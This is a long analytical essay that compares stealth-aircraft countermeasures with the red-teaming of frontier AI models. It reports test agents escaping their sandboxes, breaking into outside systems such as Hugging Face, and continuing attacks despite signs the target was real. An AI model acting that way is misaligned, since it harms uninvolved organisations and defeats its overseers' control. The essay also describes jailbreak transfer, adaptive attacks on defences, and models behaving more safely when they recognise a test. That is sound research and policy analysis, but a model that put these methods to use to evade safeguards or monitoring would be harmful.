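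Accounts differ on how far the loss was due to Serbian skill or to poor American planning. Dani called it "an outright military victory". MiGFlug's *F-117 Shootdown* reports that Serbian crews had modified their equipment to work at frequencies where stealth was less effective. National Security Journal's *Stealth Down* stresses NATO's predictable flight paths. JetsProps' *When a Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk Was Downed* also blames repeated routes. It reports that bad weather had grounded the EA-6B Prowler jamming aircraft that usually supported the F-117s, and claims that the Serbs knew this from a source in Italy.

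The claims about the modification and the Italian source are the weakest, since both come from aviation websites that offer little evidence. Neither is needed to explain the loss. The vulnerability to low frequencies was already public, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* had discussed it in February 1999. Because the routes were predictable, the battery would have known where to wait. The absence of Prowlers probably mattered too, because jamming is especially effective at hiding an aircraft with a weak echo.

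Planning software may have contributed to the predictability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-117 and the Future of Stealth* describes a program, which pilots called Elvira, that held data on known air-defence radars and worked out the best way past each. If planners used similar software in 1999, it would have tended to produce the same route every night as long as the radars and the base stayed the same. The Navy's submarine programme studied how predictable its patrols were, and a similar check on F-117 routes would have taken little effort.

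General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, was not worried about the captured wreckage. He argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* that an enemy would find it very hard to copy a stealth aircraft from pieces. This was a reasonable view of the risk of copying, but Dani had shot the aircraft down without any wreckage, and other crews could learn from his tactics.

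### When to reveal a secret weapon

A weapon that depends on secrecy cannot deter rivals who don't know about it, but telling them may help them defeat it. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that earlier scholars were too quick to conclude that states should keep such weapons secret. In a long peacetime rivalry, a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated or if the rival may be unable to counter it.

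The argument can be simplified to an inequality. Revealing a capability makes sense if

B > p × L

where B is the political benefit, p is the added chance that the rival finds a countermeasure because of the disclosure, and L is the damage if it does. Having another way to do the same job reduces L, and a rival who would struggle to respond reduces p. Window failed this test in 1942, because Germany could easily have copied it and Britain had little to gain from telling anyone.

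The result was different for stealth aircraft. In 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States had a stealth programme. The Soviet Union had known this for about five years, so the announcement added little to p. A full response would also have required radars that could guide missiles to stealthy aircraft, not just search radars that could detect them. The Pentagon kept the F-117 secret until November 1988. By then the B-2 was in production, but the F-117 was still the only stealth aircraft in service, so L was still large.

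The 1980 announcement fits the theory better than the 1988 one, but both have other possible explanations. Brown spoke in an election year, three years after Carter had cancelled the B-1, and the administration had an obvious reason to show that it had something better. By 1988 the Air Force had its own reasons to reveal the F-117, since secrecy was restricting how pilots could fly it.

The benefit to deterrence is harder to establish. President Reagan's science adviser observed that a secret programme deters nobody, and an article in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 among the successes of American strategy against the Soviet Union. Soviet military writers took stealth seriously enough to combine it with precision weapons in a theory of how war was changing, which American strategists later borrowed. This shows that they were worried, but it doesn't show that stealth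 made them give up any plan. Westwick also traces some of their thinking to leaks, which would have reached them whatever Brown announced.

Disclosure can also help countries other than the main rival. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk of technology spreading in an exchange with Green and Long (Allison, Herzog and colleagues 2020, *Correspondence*). For stealth, this risk was fairly low at first because so much of the skill was in manufacturing. Ufimtsev's theory had spread much more easily, and the Soviet Union had given it away without realizing its value.

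### What secrecy cost

Secrecy did help the engineers work quickly. Lockheed built the first Have Blue in about 20 months, with few auditors and no congressional hearings. When F-117 test flights began, the team found that the aircraft's tendency to straighten itself after a sideways slip was half as strong as it should have been. Someone had missed part of the wind-tunnel data. A full repair meant doubling the area of the tail fins, which the structure couldn't support. The team made them 50 per cent larger, limited how fast the aircraft could roll in some conditions, and agreed the compromise directly with the commander of the tactical air forces. Kaminski thinks a public programme would have had to spend several hundred million dollars and another year on the full repair.

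Secrecy made the mistake cheaper to fix, but it may also have made it more likely, because a larger group of reviewers might have caught the missing data before the aircraft flew.

Secrecy harmed training more clearly. For eight years the F-117s flew only at night, from a remote airfield in Nevada, while their pilots were officially stationed elsewhere. The United States told Britain, its closest ally, about the aircraft only in late 1985. Until then British planners could not have included it in plans for a war in Europe, and most American units could not have practised with it.

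Security also added perhaps 15 per cent to the cost of the B-2, according to Westwick, and put barriers between its designers and builders. That is a far larger share than the 1 per cent Kaminski spent on the red team, although the comparison is rough because the figures cover different budgets. The Soviet Union knew about stealth almost from the start but lacked a good way to defeat it. The red team was the part of the programme that could tell the Air Force how long the Soviet Union was likely to remain without one.

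## Who attacks frontier AI models, and under what mandate

The US Air Force could assign a red team to look for weaknesses in its own stealth aircraft because it was paying for them and could show the designs to anyone it chose. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly belong to private companies, so a government that wants to attack one before its release has to ask the company for access. Four public bodies in Britain and the United States do or fund much of this work, but none of them can force a company to hand over an unreleased model.

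How much testers can learn depends on their access. With an ordinary account, they can send prompts and read the answers, but the company's filters can block either. The company can switch some filters off so that testers see what the model would do if those filters failed. The fullest access is a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. With the weights, testers can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of finding them by trial and error. They can also retrain the model to see how easily they can remove its safeguards.

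RAND's trial on a simple image classifier showed that full access to a model isn't always necessary. Full access is also risky, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's permission.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government money. That sum must cover several years. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the institute's annual budget. The institute would then get about $80 million a year, and at that rate £360 million (about $480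 million) would last six years.

The institute has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell it how they build and train their best models, but they do let it test those models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it kept from the public because the model might find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

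Xander Davies leads the institute's red team. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. While a reporter watched, four of its experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused at first, but gave detailed instructions after an automated attack with thousands of prompts. In about six hours, the red team also got past the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtained hacking advice.

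One expert team needed six hours to get one kind of forbidden answer from one model. That time depends on the team as well as the safeguards. If OpenAI made its next safeguards twice as hard to break and the team built tools that worked twice as fast, the attack would still take six hours. The figure also does not show how long an amateur would need, or whether the same attack, once developed, would work on other requests.

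Testers can separate improvements in safeguards from improvements in attack tools by also trying their latest tools on the previous model. If those tools break the old safeguards in three hours and the new ones in six, the new safeguards are better, even if last year's team also needed six hours to break the old ones. A radar engineer would likewise fly a new jammer against both the old radar and the new one.

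The institute tells companies what it has found, and Davies says they try to fix the problem and report back. It publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. This gives developers time to repair flaws, but outsiders can't tell how many they have repaired.

Pay makes recruiting difficult. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many have turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and co-founder, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. It would now be worth far more. An institution that relies on such sacrifices can hire good people for a few years but may struggle to keep them. The US Air Force's supply of countermeasures officers nearly vanished after 1945, when wartime service ended.

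Other governments have copied the idea. Australia opened an AI security centre in 2026, after a 2025 visit by Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer. China also has a similar body.

### The American centre

The US government's civilian testing body is part of NIST, the standards agency, and tests models that companies share voluntarily. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

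ABC News reports that the government hired a director for it in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In a letter released on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). They were Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, the commerce secretary had invited both men in about April to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White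 House.

Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Dempster's task force offers some precedent for the second view, since it benefited from the attention of the Air Force's chief of staff. But the task force's job was to get equipment into service, and its superiors wanted it to succeed, whereas a testing centre sometimes has to tell its superiors that a product they have praised is unsafe.

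The end of publication seems the more serious loss. A centre that can't compel companies to act has to rely on persuasion, and published results are its best means of persuading anyone outside the government. They also let other researchers check its work. Without publishing, the centre could still influence officials and developers in private, but outsiders couldn't tell how well.

### The National Security Agency's growing role

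The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence for the United States and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Congress gave the NSA's AI Security Center a legal basis in section 6504 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. According to the summary in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, the centre must write guidance on preventing or mitigating "counter-artificial intelligence techniques", meaning attacks on AI. The centre also promotes secure AI among defence companies and the managers of national security systems.

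The NSA now calls its AI security center the Super Intelligence Security Center. The center's public web page defines its work as keeping AI from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which roughly covers poisoning, prompt injection and extraction. The page gives no figures for staff or budget.

The agency's powers over testing come from a newer document, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026). It directed security agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

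This test measures how well a model can attack computers, not how well it resists attack. The two are easy to confuse because the same people often study both. The British institute, for example, has tested whether models can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. A model's hacking ability doesn't show how strong its safeguards are. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with the order's test without anyone in government trying to jailbreak its model.

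It isn't clear how much access the NSA has obtained. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, as saying in August that it wanted "access to all the models". The article notes that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or testing one for security. Kosiba did not name any companies or say whether any had shared an unreleased model. The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

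The White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The agency can test these models without permission once they are public. But a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it, so testing before release is more useful for open-weight models than for the closed ones the programme covers.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess models and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. One candidate is MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tested American aircraft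 against Soviet radars.

GAO's criticism of officials who judged their own threat simulators supports the objection. Using outside assessors would leave some conflicts of interest, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors some of these centres. But outside assessors would be better able to notice an error than the people who made it.

### DARPA's AI Forge

AI Forge is a research programme rather than a testing body. DARPA runs it with the civilian testing centre and the National Science Foundation, which funds university science. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, invites university-led teams to propose fast-paced projects and offers them access to frontier models and the large amounts of computing these models need. The guide gives no overall budget.

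The organisers chose the research problems after a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They plan to update the list every six months. One of the programme's three areas is adversarial robustness, the ability of an AI system to keep working under deliberate attack. It has five problems:

- Making models resilient when attackers have poisoned some of the training data.
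- Defending models against opponents, including other AI systems, that keep probing and change their methods.
- Keeping a group of AI agents working together after an attacker has taken over some of them.
- Protecting models that go on learning after release, since an attacker could poison them slowly through new data.
- Measuring robustness well enough for officials to base deployment decisions on the results.

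The guide argues that companies neglect such problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. This is convincing for groups of military agents working under enemy attack, but less so for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which already cause trouble for companies' paying customers.

University teams are probably freer to publish than government testers, although the guide sets out no publication terms. But their projects are short and DARPA programmes are temporary, while long investigations like those of the Navy's submarine programme need more stable funding. AI Forge is therefore better suited to finding new techniques than to testing every new model for decades.

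### Auditors that companies choose for themselves

Companies also hire outsiders to examine their models. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included such audits, and in December they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

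The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so the companies could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. In November ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies have picked. "Entirely" is too strong, since the British institute has published its own results, but the objection to companies picking their assessors is fair. A company that picks its auditor has some reason to pick a lenient one, which gives an auditor who wants another contract some reason to be lenient. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and provide funding.

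Who assigns auditors probably matters more than who pays them. The Air Force's stealth office paid for its own red team and still got useful criticism, but it wanted to find the weaknesses before a Soviet radar crew could. AI developers also have to worry about attackers, but unlike the Air Force, they have a product to launch before their competitors do.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft by a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, would create a more demanding scheme. According to Cybersecurity Dive, every large frontier developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, would have to retain an auditor licensed by the civilian testing centre. The auditors would get sufficient access to company materials and report to the centre. Companies could still choose among licensed auditors, but a lenient auditor might lose its licence.

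### What Congress might change

Representative Trahan's office (2026) published the 2 June 2026 version of the draft. It would also give the centre $300 million over three years and have NIST and the Energy Department set up places to test AI security. The draft's most disputed provision would override state AI laws, so its opponents may not object to the centre.

A narrower bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law. The centre's duties would include evaluating and improving defences against jailbreaks, prompt injection, model extraction and several other attacks. This is a clearer mandate for countermeasure research than anything in the executive order.

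The bill would leave the centre weak in other ways. Companies would submit models voluntarily, and the director would have no power to regulate. The director could publish evaluations but would need a company's consent to include information it had provided, so a company might be able to block the details of an embarrassing result. These limits would also give companies less reason to refuse access, because no government could use what they shared to regulate them.

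The centre would not be permanent either. The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but expires five years after it becomes law. Roll Call (2026) reports that Brian Babin, chairman of the House Science Committee, wanted more money. His committee approved the bill in June by 29 votes to none. In November the centre still did not have the name or the budget that the bill would give it.

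*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in about 2025, proposes a much larger version. The centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year, and would cost a further $155 million to $275 million to set up. Some of the money would pay for a computing site that could keep model weights safe from foreign governments. The site would need only 128 to 512 advanced processors, or 0.8 to 3.2 per cent of the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Security would be the difficult part, and according to the proposal, the centre could not safely hold weights without it.

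In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in the US Senate. The bill would require a company to give the NSA's security centre any frontier model, its weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. The bill's section on access makes no exception for open-weight models.

The minimum fine for breaking this rule would be $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. That is about 7 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. What an offender must do to avoid prosecution would be a stronger threat than the fine. The attorney general would have to give the offender seven days to comply, and complying would mean taking the model off the market as well as handing it over.

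Twenty-one days should be enough to find serious flaws. The British institute reported on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it, and its red team broke OpenAI's safeguards in six hours. Twenty-one days may not be enough to repair the flaws, and Warner's bill would not require repairs. The NSA would give developers guidance that they could ignore. The executive order's 30 days would start earlier, because they come before release to trusted partners rather than to the public. If a company gave its partners the model 30 days before everyone else, the government could have it for 60 days before public release.

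Warner's bill would also have the NSA run a subsidised test-bed, a secure computing environment where companies, agencies and qualified independent experts could attack models before release. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could use it to see how a new model might affect their systems. The agency could restrict what researchers published, but only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. How much they could publish would depend largely on how the agency interpreted "proprietary", since developers might claim that the term covered nearly everything about an unreleased model.

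A 2024 proposal, summarised in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 505*, would have given the NSA's centre a research test-bed. Warner's bill would now add one to the law that Congress eventually passed. According to Quiver Quantitative, this year's intelligence bill also provides for a test-bed, but researchers could test a company's model only with the company's consent. The committee passed that bill by 14 votes to 3, according to Senator Warner's office's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

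| Proposal | Access to models | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence authorisation bill | Test-bed, with the developer's consent | Subsidised, sum not given | Passed committee, May 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed auditors, compulsory for large developers | $300 million over three years | Draft, June 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Voluntary | $20 million a year | Passed committee, June 2026 |
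| Warner's bill | Compulsory, with weights, 21 days before release | Subsidised test-bed, sum not given | Proposed, July 2026 |
| Expanded federal centre | Voluntary at first, with legal powers to be studied | $67–155 million a year, plus set-up | Think-tank proposal |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by each company | Not specified | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December 2026 |

The cheapest useful step would be to pass the House bill with a larger budget and a right to publish. Compulsory access to weights would make testing far more reliable, but only an institution that can protect the weights should have it. The NSA is much closer to being able to protect them than a civilian centre with $10 million a year.

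### Should the same agency attack rivals' AI?

Giving the job to the NSA would put defensive testing inside an agency that also spies on foreign governments. Officials told The New York Times, according to Defense One, that the agency was already experimenting with Mythos. It was using the model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This work uses AI to attack computers and does not target another country's AI. But an agency that does such work has an obvious interest in defeating foreign models too, as rivals begin to rely on them.

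Public evidence of state programmes to attack rivals' AI systems is thin. The duties that Congress gave the NSA's centre are defensive, as are all five of AI Forge's robustness problems. An opinion piece called for American countermeasures against Chinese military AI, which suggests that no such doctrine was public when it was written. The NSA says on its web page that adversaries are using and testing tools against AI systems, but it names no country and gives no examples. Armed forces kept chaff secret before they used it, so the lack of public evidence is not a good reason to think that no such programmes exist.

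The argument for combining attack and defence in one organisation is mainly about skill. People who break into foreign systems know what a capable attacker would try, and the NSA's centre advertises the "hacker mindset" it brings to defence. Terman's laboratory is a good precedent, since its engineers built jammers and also found weaknesses in American radars. Experts are also scarce, and two organisations would have to compete for them.

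The argument against having one agency both protect American models and attack Chinese ones is that the two jobs conflict when models from both countries share a flaw. The agency could be tempted not to tell the American developer about the flaw, because repairing it might reveal the attack to China.

Companies would also have more reason to distrust the testers. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on certain military uses of its models. A developer with such objections might share a model for safety testing but refuse if it thought the same agency would use the results to build weapons. The executive order partly addresses this concern by requiring protections on how the government uses the models it receives. Warner's access section would hand over the weights but contains no such limits.

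The two jobs also require different models. Defensive testers need American models before release, which only the developers can provide. Attackers need the models that a rival's armed forces are using. Anybody can download an open-weight model, but attackers would need espionage to get a secret one. An offensive programme would therefore gain little from early access to American models, except where both sides' models had the same flaws. American developers most need to hear about those shared flaws.

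A reasonable arrangement would let defensive testers of AI models and the people who attack foreign models exchange staff and techniques but make decisions separately. The Navy's submarine programme began with such a separation, and it could later share its findings with the submarine hunters without having to leave American submarines vulnerable. The defensive testers would need the right to tell a developer about a flaw immediately, even when the other group would rather they waited.

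## Stand-in models, simulated targets and containment in AI attack tests

Most outside researchers cannot get access to an unreleased model, so they try their attacks on a different one, usually an open-weight model. Testers who have the real model tend to run it in artificial surroundings, such as an invented company network. Researchers testing a defence often replace the attacker with a fixed list of attacks from earlier papers. These test surrogates can produce wrong results without anyone noticing, as simulators did in the 1980s when they made American jammers look better than they were.

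### What an attacker gains from knowing the model

An attacker without a copy of an image classifier has to build a stand-in, calculate changes to pictures that fool it, and hope that they also fool the original. In a RAND trial, Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective this is than working on the original. They trained a small neural network to sort pictures into ten categories, with 73 per cent accuracy, and then altered pictures to make it misclassify them.

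| What the attacker knew | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and design | 63 | 10% |
| Design only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent, so the network was nearly useless in every case. The attacker who knew nothing did 85 per cent as much damage as the one who knew everything. Blurring the stand-in's training pictures, to imitate an attacker with poorer data, reduced the damage by only another two points.

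Secrecy was therefore a weak defence. Zhang and colleagues also considered training several models, using one and keeping the others in reserve in case someone stole its parameters. According to the table, switching to a spare would save at most 10 points. Splitting the training data among several models also made each one weaker, so the precaution generally did more harm than good.

Frontier models may be harder to attack than RAND's network in some ways and easier in others. RAND's attacker could easily build a stand-in, and even its wrong guess at the network's design differed from the real one only in having half as many layers. Very few organisations could build a stand-in for a frontier model. Pictures are also easier to attack than prompts, because an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly, while a small change of wording can have large and unpredictable effects. But RAND's attacker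 never tried anything on the real network beforehand, whereas anyone with a chatbot account can try prompt after prompt on the real model, even if its weights are secret.

Zhang and colleagues warned that results would vary from case to case and advised the Pentagon to repeat the measurements on the models it actually uses.

### Attacks that carry over between language models

An attack transfers when it is developed on one model and also works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied transfer among 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. They gave every model the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts, ten times each, and had another AI model score the answers, about two million in all. They then checked, for each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, how well an attack's strength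 on the first model predicted its success on the second.

Jailbreaks were more likely to transfer when they worked strongly on the first model and when the two models had similar internal representations. To measure similarity, the team gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest representations in each model. If the two lists for a prompt share 60 entries, they contain 140 different entries in total, so the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models. Some dissimilar models also shared weaknesses, so a low score doesn't show that a model is safe from another's jailbreaks.

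Angell and colleagues also made a stand-in more realistic by training it to imitate the target model's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks developed on the stand-in then worked better on the target. This resembles building a radar simulator from intercepted signals. The method helps testers who cannot get the real model, but attackers can use it too, which is another reason to doubt that keeping weights secret offers much protection.

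Results from other studies vary widely. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports that attacks chosen on a small model also worked well on larger models of the same family, and sometimes on another company's models. In *GUARD* (2025), jailbreaks from one method succeeded on a second model in more than 60 per cent of attempts for every pair of models, and in 82 per cent for the best pair. Jailbreaks from a rival method succeeded in 28 per cent of attempts against GPT-3.5. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which jailbreaks developed on two open models succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and "over 45%" of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

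Nearly all these models are at least two years old, and none of the results covers a 2026 frontier model with its filters on, so the percentages are a poor guide to present risk. The link between similarity and transfer seems more likely to last, and it was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters than among the others.

When a jailbreak works on a stand-in model, testers can try it on the real one. They learn much less from a failure, because the real model may have weaknesses that the stand-in lacks.

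### Old attacks and attackers who adapt

A stand-in attacker can mislead testers even when they have the right model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their developers' own tests. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let the attackers see how each defence responded, change their approach and use a lot of computing power.

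| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Stresses the user's own request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Filters text with a separate model | Above 90% |
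| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden check | Every case tried |
| MELON | Uses a hidden check | 76–95% |

On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. The models behind the defences included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used with Model Armor, and Llama 3.3 70B, used with MELON.

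Attackers who did not know how the MELON defence worked succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and those with full knowledge succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Keeping the defence secret helped more than secrecy had in RAND's trial, but most attacks still succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants. On some of the same problems, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The comparison was uneven, with hundreds of people against one program, but a real company's chatbot also faces many attackers.

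The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested them on different tasks. They also don't measure how much work each attack took. A defence that makes an attack take ten days instead of ten minutes may be well worth having, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

Testing a defence on old attacks is like testing a jammer against a simulator of a radar that the enemy has since replaced. A good result shows that the equipment would have worked in the past. The AI test is worse in one respect, because developers often train their defences on published attacks, and a test that uses similar attacks partly measures how well the defence has learned those examples. On a radar range, the closest equivalent of an adaptive attacker is a closed-loop emitter, which reacts to what the aircraft does. The F-35 programme waited longest for those emitters,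 and skilled attackers with time to adapt are expensive too.

### Models that recognise a test

Radar operators can tell when their radar is being tested, and they keep some signals in reserve for war. Unlike a radar, a language model can often tell for itself when it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which frontier models distinguished records of tests from records of real use much more accurately than chance.

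This matters if the model then behaves differently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic intervened in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its tendency to say that it was in a test. In some cases, the model became more likely to misbehave when given the chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess another frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

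An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model recognises 80 of every 100 tests. It misbehaves in 1 per cent of those, and in 10 per cent of the tests it takes for real use. Testers would measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

although the rate in real use is 10 per cent.

The testers might try to correct this by discarding every test in which the model's output mentions being tested. If that removes half of the recognised tests, 40 recognised and 20 unrecognised tests remain. The measured rate becomes (40 × 1% + 20 × 10%) / 60, or 4 per cent, which is still less than half the true figure.

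Evidence from 2026 suggests that silent recognition of tests is a real problem. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, what models learn about tests during training may make them behave more safely in tests even when they never mention being in one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its own experiments, but acknowledges that they probably sometimes noticed without saying so. Testers can't apply a standard correction, because in earlier experiments the effect of awareness differed between models in size and even in direction.

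### How OpenAI's tests reached Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had switched off the companies' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The agents usually had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag.

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got past both barriers by exploiting a service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical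 report. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The immediate cause was a set of tasks that the agents could not complete. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

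METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated the attack with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but wrongly thought the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so the attack did not improve their scores.

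OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to this test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. British radar operators made a similar mistake in 1942, when they reported German jamming on their screens as a fault.

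METR's counts are approximate because its investigators spent only six days on site and relied on AI tools that often made mistakes to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but METR judged that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report pointed out.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests and the British institute's open ones

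OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left them connected.

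In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour, and used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had noticed nothing. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search.

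Anthropic at first called these events mainly operational failures. In September, it withdrew that view in a longer assessment and also blamed the models, for recklessness and for interpreting evidence in ways that suited their task. Researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

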